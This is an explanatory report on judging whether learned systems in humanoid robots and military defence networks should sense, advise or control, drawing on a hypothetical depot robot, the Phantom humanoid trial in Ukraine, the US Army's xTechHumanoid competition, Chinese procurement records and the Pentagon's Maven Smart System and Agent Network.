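# AI in humanoid robots and military defence networks: judging whether a learned system should sense, advise or control

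## What it means to give a learned system a sensing or control role

A humanoid robot has a body shaped like a person's, usually with two arms and two legs. A defence network links the sensors, databases, command software and weapons that a military uses to find things, decide what to do about them and act. Both increasingly depend on learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of the hand-written rules that older software followed. In a humanoid, a learned system may locate a cup in a camera image and move the arm that lifts it. In a defence network, it may mark a vehicle in drone video, and a person or another program then acts on the mark.

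The harm from an error depends largely on what people and machines do with a learned system's output. In a sensing role, the system reports what is present, and people or other machines rely on the report. In an advisory role, it recommends or ranks actions and a person decides. In a control role, its output moves a machine or triggers an action without a person deciding each time.

### One detector in three roles

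In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a humanoid robot patrols a military depot and meets 10,000 people a month. Ten of them are intruders, and the other 9,990 are soldiers, drivers and contractors who are authorised to be there. A learned detector gives each person a score, and at first a high score only raises an alert in the guardroom. Later, the depot's owner considers letting the robot block a person's way.

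The owner can move the system from sending alerts to blocking people without retraining it. Suppose the guards complain about too many alerts, so a technician makes the software sort them by urgency and suggest "challenge" or "let pass" for each. The system now has an advisory role. The technician then adds a button that sends the robot to stand in front of the person, and a guard presses it each time. On busy nights the guards press it late, so the technician adds a timer that sends the robot unless someone cancels within ten seconds, which gives the system a control role. Each change took a few lines of ordinary code, and the detector makes the same mistakes it made in the first month. But when it wrongly flags a contractor, a robot now stops that person in a corridor, whereas before a guard only had to look at a screen. Since harmless people outnumber intruders 999 to 1, even a low false-alarm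 rate can mean that most of the people stopped are harmless.

A robot that only senses still poses risks. Its alert threshold determines which people the guards are not alerted to, and a guard who trusts the robot may stop keeping watch.

A system with a "human in the loop" waits for a person to approve each action, while one with a "human on the loop" acts unless a supervisor stops it. The first is therefore advisory, at least on paper, but the second has a control role however attentive the supervisor is.

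Official usage is looser. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports that revised American targeting doctrine contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with future ones in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. Initiating an action is different from approving it, since software that proposes a strike for an officer to confirm has arguably initiated the strike but still waits for approval. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a phrase that doesn't specify which decisions are critical. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that people often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that American policy does not contain. Even "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, according to Tan (2026),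 in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A buyer can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking what the machine does if nobody touches the controls. Its role is advisory if it waits and control if it goes ahead.

Weapons can follow the same path as the depot robot. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) still classes a weapon as semi-autonomous when software finds and tracks potential targets, points them out to an operator, ranks the selected targets and decides when to fire, as long as the operator chooses the targets. Nearly every other step can be automatic, and a fairly small engineering change would remove the operator's choice.

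### How training differs from programming

A programmed version of the depot's alert might go off if a person comes within five metres and the reader finds no valid badge. An engineer can point to that rule in the code, state when it applies and change it without changing anything else. The learned detector has no such rule. Engineers collect images of people, label some as intruders, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels well enough. Nobody writes down what an intruder looks like, and nobody could, because whether someone is an intruder depends on permission, not appearance. The detector learns from the examples instead of a definition, so if most of the labelled intruders happened to be walking at night, darkness itself may raise the score.

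In robots, too, learning from examples is replacing hand-written rules. *Introducing Helix 02*, the American robot maker Figure's account of its control software, describes a network with 10 million weights that replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code for keeping the body stable and its motion natural. Figure trained the network in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. Nobody can hold that much code in mind either, and programs of that size also have untested parts. But a reviewer can search the code for the line that limits a joint's force, whereas the weights contain no comparable line.

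A learned system's behaviour depends on the data used to train it. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works, most of them on networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. In tests of one such model, π0.5, training data from other robots and other surroundings affected its performance in homes the robot had never entered. Web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. A new version of a model can also behave very differently from the old one under the same name. The chip maker NVIDIA reported that its humanoid model GR00T followed language instructions 46.6% of the time in version N1 and 93.3% in version N1.5, after changes to both the network and its training. The owner of an N1 robot could not have predicted the new behaviour from the old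 test results.

A complete specification would state the right output for every possible input, so that a tester could check the system's outputs against it. It is possible to come close to this for a badge rule, but no such specification exists for "stop intruders without endangering anyone", so testers try cases and judge the results instead.

There are soon too many possible cases to test them all. Suppose eight things vary at the depot (light, distance, clothing, posture, weather, camera angle, crowding and what the person carries), with ten settings each. That gives 100 million combinations, so testers try a sample. A system that fails in 1% of trials would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 300 trials without a failure are decent evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But this evidence applies only to conditions like those the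 testers sampled.

Robot benchmarks show how narrow those conditions can be. Kadam and Parsa report that two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. When other researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, both models fell to 0%. The newer π0.5 did better but still scored only 38% on one group of tasks. In a separate set of tests, changing the camera viewpoint or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the instruction. The original scores were accurate for the scenes tested, but a buyer could not rely on them as a measure of general skill.

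### The parts of a humanoid

A humanoid's control software usually has layers that run at different speeds. A command such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", Figure's example for its robot, passes through the machine in roughly this order.

The robot first collects data from cameras in its head and palms, touch sensors in its fingertips that register as little as three grams, and sensors that report the position of every joint. A vision-language model, a network that links images with text, takes in the scene and the instruction and produces a goal. In Figure's design, this goal is a string of numbers that no supervisor can read. Kadam and Parsa describe other designs, in which the model outputs the next subtask in words, or a path drawn on the image, for a separately trained controller to follow. With these designs, an owner can have a person or a rule check the plan before the robot moves.

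The system then has to turn the goal into movement. Strictly speaking, the vision-language-action model is the vision-language model and an action module together. In *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on the first NVIDIA version, the vision-language part has 1.34 billion of the 2.2 billion weights and feeds a module that generates motor actions in chunks of 16. At the reported 120 actions a second, one chunk lasts about 0.13 seconds. Figure's equivalent layer sets target positions for all the joints 200 times a second.

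The balance and joint controller sits under it and, in Figure's robot, issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. It receives the state of the joints and the motion of the body, but no camera images. If someone steps in front of the robot, this layer can't detect them before contact. A robot whose proposed job is to stand in people's way therefore depends on the layers above for any avoidance.

Kadam and Parsa note that most humanoids still use a separately trained body controller of this sort. The interface between the layers is a natural place for limits. *HODAgent* (2026) describes a control system on the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, in which an adapter checks each chosen action against the robot in use and applies that robot's limits before passing the action to the motion planner. The planner then breaks a request to walk some distance into bounded pieces. A depot could add a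 programmed rule at the same point, such as a top speed near people, that holds whatever the learned layers output.

Makers' names for the layers are a poor guide to what the layers do. "System 1" in Figure's robot is a learned network that turns camera images into joint targets, while in *HODAgent* it is a planner for motion commands. It is safer to check each layer's inputs and outputs. Some layers may also run outside the robot. Every model with named hardware in the survey's comparison runs on a desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud, and some reach the robot over a network, so a lost connection becomes a control problem.

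A buyer also cannot judge reliability from a system's architecture. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure published no error rates for its kitchen demonstration and did not say how many attempts it made to get the footage.

### The parts of a defence network

A defence network spreads a similar chain over many places and owners. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, as its main example. Delta takes in reports from surveillance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors, electronic-warfare sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who write to a chatbot.

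Sensor fusion combines such readings into one estimate. If a microphone array and a drone both detect something near the same crossroads, the software must decide whether to show one vehicle or two. Object recognition attaches a label, such as "truck" or "launcher", usually with a score. The two steps can come in either order, and a mistake in one can cause a mistake in the other.

Command software puts the result on a map, and may also rank targets, assign tasks and keep aircraft out of each other's way. Products differ in how many of these functions they cover. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, began as a tool for intelligence and targeting. CSIS contrasts it with software that plans missions and directs thousands of drones in real time. The chain ends with a weapon or its operator, often after passing through several people. A typical strike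 with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

CSIS argues that software which selects targets and directs force is itself a weapon system, even if it runs only on a server. Part of that argument is a forecast, since CSIS expects such software to work without an operator "soon" and concedes that nobody has fielded full autonomy on the drones themselves. For judging a system's role, though, CSIS is right to focus on the software. The control role belongs to whatever makes the last choice that no person reviews, and that may be a ranking program several steps before the weapon.

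### What the two machines share, and where they differ

In both machines, each stage works on the previous stage's output, often without access to the original evidence. The command map shows "launcher" without the blurred frame behind the label, and the balance controller receives joint targets without the camera image. Errors also add up across stages. The system in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025), which combined a planner, learned skills and a body controller on a Unitree G1, completed 73% of its real-world trials. For comparison, three stages that each work 90% of the time and fail independently would together succeed about 73% of the time.

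Humanoid robots and defence networks differ in how much time people have to approve actions and in what happens when the system stops. Nobody can approve 1,000 motor commands a second, so people have to approve a humanoid's tasks rather than its individual movements. A defence network usually leaves more time for a person to approve each engagement, though less when a missile is approaching. A network can also hold fire and remain in the same state, whereas a two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over, possibly onto someone nearby.

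The military also has fewer reliable labels for training and testing. A robot's owner can see within seconds whether the bowl reached the counter, but after a strike, the military may never learn whether the truck was a launcher. The network also faces opponents who adapt, unlike the objects in a kitchen, and the American directive requires weapons to work "against adaptive adversaries". The depot robot falls between the two cases because most of the people it meets are colleagues, but a few want to fool it.

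### The order of the steps

The depot's owner can take the decision in this order.

1. Find out what comparable robots and networks do in daily use, apart from what their makers show on video.
2. Test whether the detector recognises intruders at this site, and count the misses separately from the false alarms.
3. Work out whether more sensors would add evidence of their own or would fail together with the cameras.
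4. Test whether the robot can walk, stop and take a push without hurting anyone.
5. If a language model advises the guards, test its advice separately.
6. Check that the guard on duty has the time, the information and the authority to overrule the machine.
7. Secure the robot and its links against people who would like it to look the other way.
8. Approve one version for one role in one place.
9. Keep watching, and withdraw the approval if the results get worse.

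Cheap tests that can rule out the proposed role come early. If a detector misses most intruders, there is no point asking whether to block them, and recorded video is enough to find that out without a walking robot. Approval comes late because it depends on evidence from the other steps. The owner may also have to write the approval rules from scratch, since the American directive, for example, does not apply to unarmed platforms.

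When the detector's role changes, the owner has to return to the second step, even if the detector itself is unchanged. The measured error rates may still hold, but the owner accepted them for a machine that could only raise an alert.

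## Finding out what humanoid robots do today

The depot's owner can avoid much testing by first finding out what humanoids already do elsewhere, but reliable accounts are scarce. According to *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, a proposal from NIST, the American standards institute, nobody has rigorously compared humanoids since the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest organised by the Pentagon's research agency. The Robot Report quotes a complaint that "marketing videos have filled the gap." *Team Kaist's Robot Wins DARPA Robotics Challenge with Wall-Cutting Tool* (2015) describes the contest's final, in which 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks with robots that ran on onboard power and had a severely degraded link to their operators. NIST now proposes a short set of walking and handling tasks as a minimum standard.

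### How to read a deployment claim

A claim such as "humanoids have reached the front" leaves out most of what a buyer needs. The owner can ask for it piece by piece:

1. Who or what controlled the robot? Under teleoperation, a person controls it from a distance. A scripted robot repeats a route or a set of movements that somebody fixed beforehand. An autonomous robot chooses its movements from what its sensors pick up.
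2. How many robots took part, and for how many hours?
3. What was the setting, and who prepared it?
4. How often did a person step in, whether to take over the controls, restart the software or lift the robot off the floor?
5. Who says so, and were they in a position to know?

A person and a learned system often share control of a humanoid. A person with a headset may steer the robot while a learned controller keeps it upright, so "AI-powered" can accurately describe a robot that never decides where to go. For the depot, the owner needs to know whether a person or the learned system chose the route and decided which person to approach.

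Two Chinese contests show how much these details matter. Rocking Robots' *Tien Kung 3.0 wins robot warrior challenge with fully autonomous run* reports that the winning humanoid, developed by X-Humanoid, completed every task autonomously, while other entrants relied on manual help or pre-set routes. On video, a robot following a pre-set route can look just like an autonomous one. The second contest was held inside a working Beijing fire brigade, and only three teams finished, according to eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills*. Engineers from one of those teams, UniX AI, had allowed their robot up to three attempts to line up for the extinguisher task, and it needed two. A Tiangong robot (another spelling of Tien Kung) completed one of three stages. Autonomous success on one course was evidently a poor guide to success on another, even within one family of robots.

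### The Phantom trial in Ukraine

In February 2026 Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine. The company called this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre. Much of the coverage goes back to two American reports, *March of the Machines* in TIME (Campbell, 2026) and a later one from CNBC. The owner should count articles that repeat the same interview as one source, even if there are twenty of them.

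The retellings also disagree. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (2026), which relays TIME, reports that the robots went to Ukraine initially to support frontline reconnaissance. Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*, which relays CNBC, describes a "pilot demonstration" centred on logistics in dangerous areas. RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи вже воюють в Україні* makes the strongest claim, that the robots mostly carried ammunition and food to positions under fire. But UNITED24 Media reported that Foundation "hopes to eventually deploy" its robots closer to the front. The robots may have moved forward between these last two reports, or the retelling may have exaggerated a supply run behind the lines.

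Bug's *Humanoidni roboti već se testiraju u Ukrajini, naoružane verzije moguće do 2027* has the fullest list of tasks: moving equipment and supplies between locations, reconnaissance, mapping the inside of buildings, and inspecting and securing them. It draws on the company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak. Pathak, who also told CNBC that the trial had "already proven the robot's potential" for moving cargo, was in a position to know but was also trying to sell robots.

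It is unclear who steered the robots in Ukraine. In EY's *Humanoid robots going to war?*, a visitor to Foundation describes teleoperating a Phantom with a virtual-reality headset to make it walk and punch. Politis' *Η Ουκρανία δοκιμάζει στο πεδίο της μάχης τα πρώτα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ* describes a design in which the robot can handle its own movement and navigation while people keep any lethal decision. The same machine could work in both ways, and neither account shows which one the company used in Ukraine. Accounts of the trial list the robots' tasks but not how long they operated, how far they travelled or how often people intervened, so a serious buyer would ask Foundation for the operating logs.

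The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that two robots went to Ukraine and did some unarmed support work there. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* also distinguishes "tested in Ukraine" from "deployed in combat", and states that no humanoid has fired a weapon in a conflict. Parakilas's *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, challenged developers to achieve the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months. He is unlikely to have set that goal if he thought the Phantoms had already met it.

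The reported faults are more informative than the reported successes, since a company has little reason to invent faults. Thubron's *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield* cites CNBC's report that the MK-1 could carry only about 20 kg, was not waterproof and lacked the battery life for use at scale. RBC-Ukraine's *Испытания в Украине помогли усовершенствовать робота Phantom MK2* reports that the trial also showed that field robots need stronger joints and the ability to get up by themselves after a fall. Being unable to get up undermines the robot's purpose, because if it falls in a place too dangerous for soldiers, the army either loses it or has to send a soldier to fetch it.

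Foundation says that its next model, the Phantom MK2, fixes some of these problems, but published figures for its load differ. Zambian Observer gives double the MK-1's 20 kg, which would be 40 kg. Bug gives about 80 kg and calls that almost three times the first model's load, though it is four times. RBC-Ukraine gives 91 kg. Changes to the design may explain some of the difference, but a buyer should wait for a measured load, carried over a stated distance and type of ground.

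### Foundation's contracts and its plans for weapons

Foundation's reported $24 million in Pentagon contracts does not show military use. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*, drawing on CNBC and WIRED, reports that several of the contracts came with Boardwalk Robotics, a Florida company that Foundation bought in late 2024. Others came through a research partner, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). This contradicts an earlier article from April 2026, Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*, which described a single contract that the company had "recently secured".

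RBC-Ukraine's Ukrainian-language report also says the trial's success made the $24 million possible. That cannot be true of the contracts Foundation inherited, which predate the trial by more than a year. The money also pays for research. Thubron describes feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling, and The Next Web points out that the $24 million is not a production order. The contracts are decent evidence that the American military is interested in humanoids, but no evidence that a unit relies on one.

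Claims about weapons have grown in a similar way. The Independent (Uganda) (2026) describes a demonstration in late February at which a Phantom brandished a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica of an M-16 rifle. In Ukrainska Pravda's summary, the robot "can operate" small arms from pistols to M-16 rifles. Firing a rifle requires more than the grip needed to hold a replica, because the robot must also aim, absorb the recoil and stay on its feet.

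Foundation's plans are more ambitious than its demonstrations. Co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, wants the robot to use "any kind of weapon that a human can". Militarnyi's *Ukraine Receives Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots for Testing* reports planned trials with the US Marine Corps in which Phantom would learn to place explosives on doors to help troops enter buildings more safely. In July 2026, Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* relayed the company's view that humanoids may become weapons by 2027. In November, RBC-Ukraine reported that the company's defence work concentrated on logistics, with armed versions possible if the American military asked for them.

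Foundation says that a person must make the final decision on using force. But Pathak told CNBC that the company's robots will need to make fully autonomous decisions in some time-critical situations. If those decisions include firing, the robot would advise most of the time but take control when a person has the least time to correct it. A buyer should ask which situations he means.

Production targets also deserve caution. Politis reports a goal of up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027, while RBC-Ukraine reports that early production of the MK2 will start only at the beginning of that year. The company missed its payroll on 30 October 2026. *South Korea's Base Group Prepares a $150 Million Lifeline* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a possible $150 million investment from the conglomerate had not closed as of 22 November. Robots need spare parts and software updates for years, so the supplier's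 finances affect whether a robot will still work after its first serious fault.

### The US Army's humanoid competition

The US Army's xTechHumanoid competition let military evaluators watch the robots for themselves. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) sets out the rules. Companies submitted a five-page paper and an optional short video. The Army offered up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million in follow-on awards, which is little for developing weapons but reasonable for surveying the market. The roles it was considering included reconnaissance, security, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials, and attack and defence in towns.

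The Army received 103 papers and picked ten finalists. Nine of them demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, and the Army chose five winners the next day. Kent, in *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*, the Army's own account, lists what each of them makes:

- IHMC Robotics built Alex, a humanoid with ballistic protection and joints that withstand impacts.
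- ACES Group makes a power system that ranges from large field storage to the batteries inside a robot.
- Hydroplane makes a compact mobile generator.
- Ras Labs makes fingertip sensors that detect force, shape and slipping.
- Velocity Explorations writes software that turns a commander's intent into separate robot actions.

Of the five winners, only Alex is a complete humanoid, as Channel 24's *Військові гуманоїди виходять із лабораторій* notes, although the rules allowed for two prizes in that category. Two of the other four winners work on power, which fits the complaints about the MK-1's battery. A headline about "five winners of the Army's humanoid competition" could easily make readers think that five robots are ready for service.

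The demonstrations were also short. NCMS's agenda, *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9*, allotted ACES and Velocity 70 minutes each for the demonstration, pitch and questions. Kent describes Alex as having "hybrid autonomy combining artificial intelligence and human control", which does not specify how much of the work the person does. A buyer would need to ask who steered Alex in each task at Quantico, and how often somebody had to step in. The competition aimed to assess what commercial humanoid technology could contribute to future operations, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, so a prize suggests promise but does not establish that a robot is ready for service.

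The competition and the Ukraine trial are connected, so treating them as separate American successes may count one line of machines twice. IBTimes UK reports that Foundation based the Phantom MK-1 on Boardwalk's humanoid, which was also called Alex, and IHMC was Foundation's research partner.

### Chinese military records

The best evidence on China is a Reuters review of more than 100 procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other records. The Straits Times published it in September 2026 as *From dance floor to war*. The records range from procurement notices to fantasy, and each type supports a different conclusion.

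A tender is evidence that someone intended to buy. In May 2025 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sought one humanoid robot with installation and training. Four months later, a notice for a humanoid perception and handling system gave a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology. Reuters could not establish whether anyone filled these orders. In June 2026 the PLA set aside about $300,000 for equipment to collect and label data from humanoids' cameras, radar and motion sensors, and to record which kinds of ground they can cross. Because a learned system depends on its training data, this is arguably the most informative of the three, and it suggests that the PLA is still gathering the data from which a military humanoid would learn.

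Studies and contests show what the planners have in mind. In August 2025, researchers at the university's test centre in Xi'an published a paper on clearing an enemy-held building floor by floor and room by room. Two assault teams would share six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles, and would work with ground troops. The researchers modelled the operation with equipment they expected within five to ten years. They did not specify the robots' weapons, their rules for opening fire or what they would do if they met civilians. A university competition in June 2025 included a simulated infiltration behind enemy lines. In another event, robots checked identities and patrolled military bases, which is close to what the depot's owner wants, but a robot entered in a contest is still far from being able to work a night shift.

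In August 2026 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented Fuxi as a full-size humanoid for sentry duty, reconnaissance, patrol and dangerous work. Norinco says it can pair Fuxi with a teleoperation system. If a human operator drives the robot, "capable of sentry duty" may mean little more than that a person can stand guard remotely. An AI-generated video from the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, in which robots overwhelm Taiwan's defences, is evidence only about propaganda.

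Reuters found no evidence that China has deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. This does not rule out trials of unarmed robots, and a secret deployment might leave no public trace. But the finding is consistent with reported technical limits. Reuters describes the robots as energy-intensive and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences, who had no obvious reason to play the technology down, wrote that humanoids still have unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence.

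### Factories and warehouses

The same review cites BofA Global Research's estimate that Chinese manufacturers accounted for about 95% of humanoid shipments worldwide in 2025. That share matters to a military buyer, who has to consider the security of the hardware. But it is weak evidence of what work the robots do, because a shipped robot may go to a production line, a university laboratory or a stage show.

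Claims about factory work are in principle easier to check than claims about the battlefield, because factories already count parts, minutes and stoppages, and the customer can confirm or correct the maker's figures. Claims that only name places are of little use. The Independent (Uganda), for example, reports tests of Phantom in factories and dockyards "from Atlanta to Singapore", but to judge those tests a buyer would need to know the task, the number of robots and the hours at each site.

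A large total is more informative when divided by the number of robots and the days they worked. In an invented example, a maker announces that its robots moved 60,000 boxes in six months. If three robots each worked 125 days, each moved 160 boxes a day, or one every three minutes over an eight-hour shift. That rate could still be worth paying for if the robots worked alone at night. But if they needed help once every 40 boxes, each robot would need help four times a shift, and the warehouse would have to keep a person nearby. The setting also matters, because a robot that moves identical boxes behind a fence provides almost no evidence about one that meets 10,000 people a month.

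How much money a humanoid robot saves depends on how many hours it works and how much human operation it needs. Politis reports that Foundation planned to lease the MK-1 for about $100,000 a year and expected round-the-clock operation to replace several human shifts in industry. At 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time shift, the lease costs $50 an hour. At 6,000 hours it costs about $17. Charging, repairs and falls all reduce the hours worked, so the buyer should ask for measurements of them. A teleoperated robot with one full-time operator saves no labour, though it may keep that operator out of danger.

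bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom* reports that Foundation has sent two of its humanoid robots to Ukraine and has suggested they could cost less than $20,000 each, but only if it builds 500,000.

### Legs, wheels and tracks

Wheels and tracks are simpler than legs, so a humanoid shape needs a justification. The usual one is that people design places and tools to suit the human body. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told CNBC that stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors could give humanoids an advantage over tracked or four-legged robots in some urban fighting. If a robot's hands can use existing tools and weapons, an army also doesn't have to design special ones. LeBlanc adds that humanoids could enter bunkers that drones cannot reach, and that a heat signature like a person's might confuse the enemy.

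Much of this argument concerns what a humanoid could do once it works. A humanoid benefits from stairs only if it can climb them reliably with a useful load, which is a matter for the control tests. The humanoid shape also has immediate drawbacks. The robot uses energy just to stay upright. A Phantom has about 20 motors, according to bzh.life, and a minor fault could disable any of them. By IHMC's own figures, as reported by Channel 24, the roughly 85 kg Alex runs for a little over two hours on a battery and carries just over 15 kg.

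Wheeled and tracked robots have been used far more than humanoids. Infostart cites data from Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, that ground robots carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, from delivering supplies to evacuating the wounded. That is about 225 a day, in the month before the two Phantoms arrived. The data doesn't include a success rate or how many of the robots a person was driving, but it reflects routine work on a much larger scale than any humanoid trial in Ukraine.

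Parakilas says wheeled and tracked robots are simpler and cheaper than humanoids, have a lower profile, and may be more survivable. Legs would not solve the problems of power, communications and electronic jamming, which affect any ground robot. In the Reuters report, Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, sees potential in a machine that can walk, climb and handle objects. But for simple reconnaissance or supply, she expects four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots to be cheaper and easier to deploy in numbers.

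The choice therefore depends more on the building than on the state of AI. If the depot has level floors and automatic doors, the owner can put the same detector on a wheeled robot, which will probably cost less and won't fall on anyone if it loses power. If the patrol includes ladders or doors with handles, a humanoid is worth testing. The owner could still compare it with installing a few ramps, some door openers and a fixed camera at the top of the stairs.

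## Finding out what AI does in defence networks

Most of the learned software in a defence network runs inside closed command posts, where the public can't watch it as they can a humanoid robot at a trade fair. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, notes that most federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses, but the Pentagon does not. The auditors picked their military cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Most public information therefore comes from officials who want funding and companies that want contracts. Their statements are decent evidence that a system exists, but weaker evidence that it works.

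It helps to follow one piece of information through the network, such as a few seconds of drone video showing a vehicle, and ask at each stage what the software does with it and who acts on the result.

### From drone video to a marked target

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that in 2017 analysts typically spent 16-hour days searching drone footage for small anomalies. Project Maven began that year as an attempt to use image-recognition software in a sensing role, searching the footage and alerting an analyst when something of interest appeared.

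The Maven Smart System grew out of the project. The government owns it, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, develops it. The system takes in much more than video. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports, citing Palantir's own demonstrations, that it uses more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. Software trained on millions of labelled images finds and classifies objects. On the operator's screen, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

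The markings look alike but come from different sources. A yellow box comes from a learned system. The position of a friendly unit comes from navigation data, which the US military had struggled to combine from its many sources before Maven put it on one map, according to Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). A no-strike zone presumably comes from a list that people maintain. If a building has no blue outline, the commander can't tell whether somebody checked it or nobody ever entered it. A test of Maven's recognition therefore covers only part of what the screen shows, and retraining the detector would not fix a missing entry.

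### From a marked target to a proposed strike

Once the vehicle has a yellow box, a function called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender advises which weapon and munition to use against it. Despite its name, the function may not be a learned system, since hand-written rules about range, fuel and warheads could do the same matching. The difference matters because a reviewer could read such rules but not a network's weights.

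Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also relays a report that, using Maven, roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If those 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. Whitworth was describing a capacity, and the corps may never work at that rate, but saying that a person decides means little unless we know how long that person has for each decision.

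The number of Maven users has grown quickly. Tom's Hardware gave a figure of more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, Stanley gave over 50,000 in May, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gave over 100,000 in September. Officials may have counted different things each time, but a large increase is plausible because access has widened. In the Marine Corps, only selected commands could use Maven until October, and only through a secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new licence opened it to the whole service, including the reserves.

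Many of these people probably never choose a target. Marines now file their routine situation reports through Maven. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting among its newer uses. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's estimate that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. The user count therefore measures how widely the Pentagon has adopted Maven, but not how often learned recognition leads to a strike.

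### The agents that search for options

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, one of seven priority projects in its AI strategy. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) explains that an agent is software that performs tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) published the official release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, which describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses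 of action and that the first uses include "predictive targeting".

The original Maven software detected the vehicle in the footage, and a person decided whether it deserved attention. Agent Network would have software make part of that decision. An agent could link the vehicle to an intercepted call and last week's satellite image, then present it to the commander as one of several options.

According to the release, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Whether that is true depends on what "select" means. Suppose the agents find 40 vehicles and present three. The commander chooses freely among the three, but the software has already rejected 37 that no person looked at. The network would still be advising, but it would have more influence over the outcome than the word "options" suggests.

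The assurance also rests on the department's word alone. In the release, the department promises rigorous testing and oversight but gives no test results. It says it "launched" the network, but Stanley says "we are building" it, so the release is weak evidence that any commander was using the agents in June.

### What officials claim about Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, is the largest reported use of Maven so far. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the system helped process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Terrill writes that defence officials told reporters they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Stanley writes that by mid-May, Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets.

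These figures are at least compatible. Two thousand targets in four days is 500 a day, and 13,000 would take 26 days at that rate. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* quotes Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, as saying that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. But he may have got his figures from the same officials, in which case the agreement is little extra evidence.

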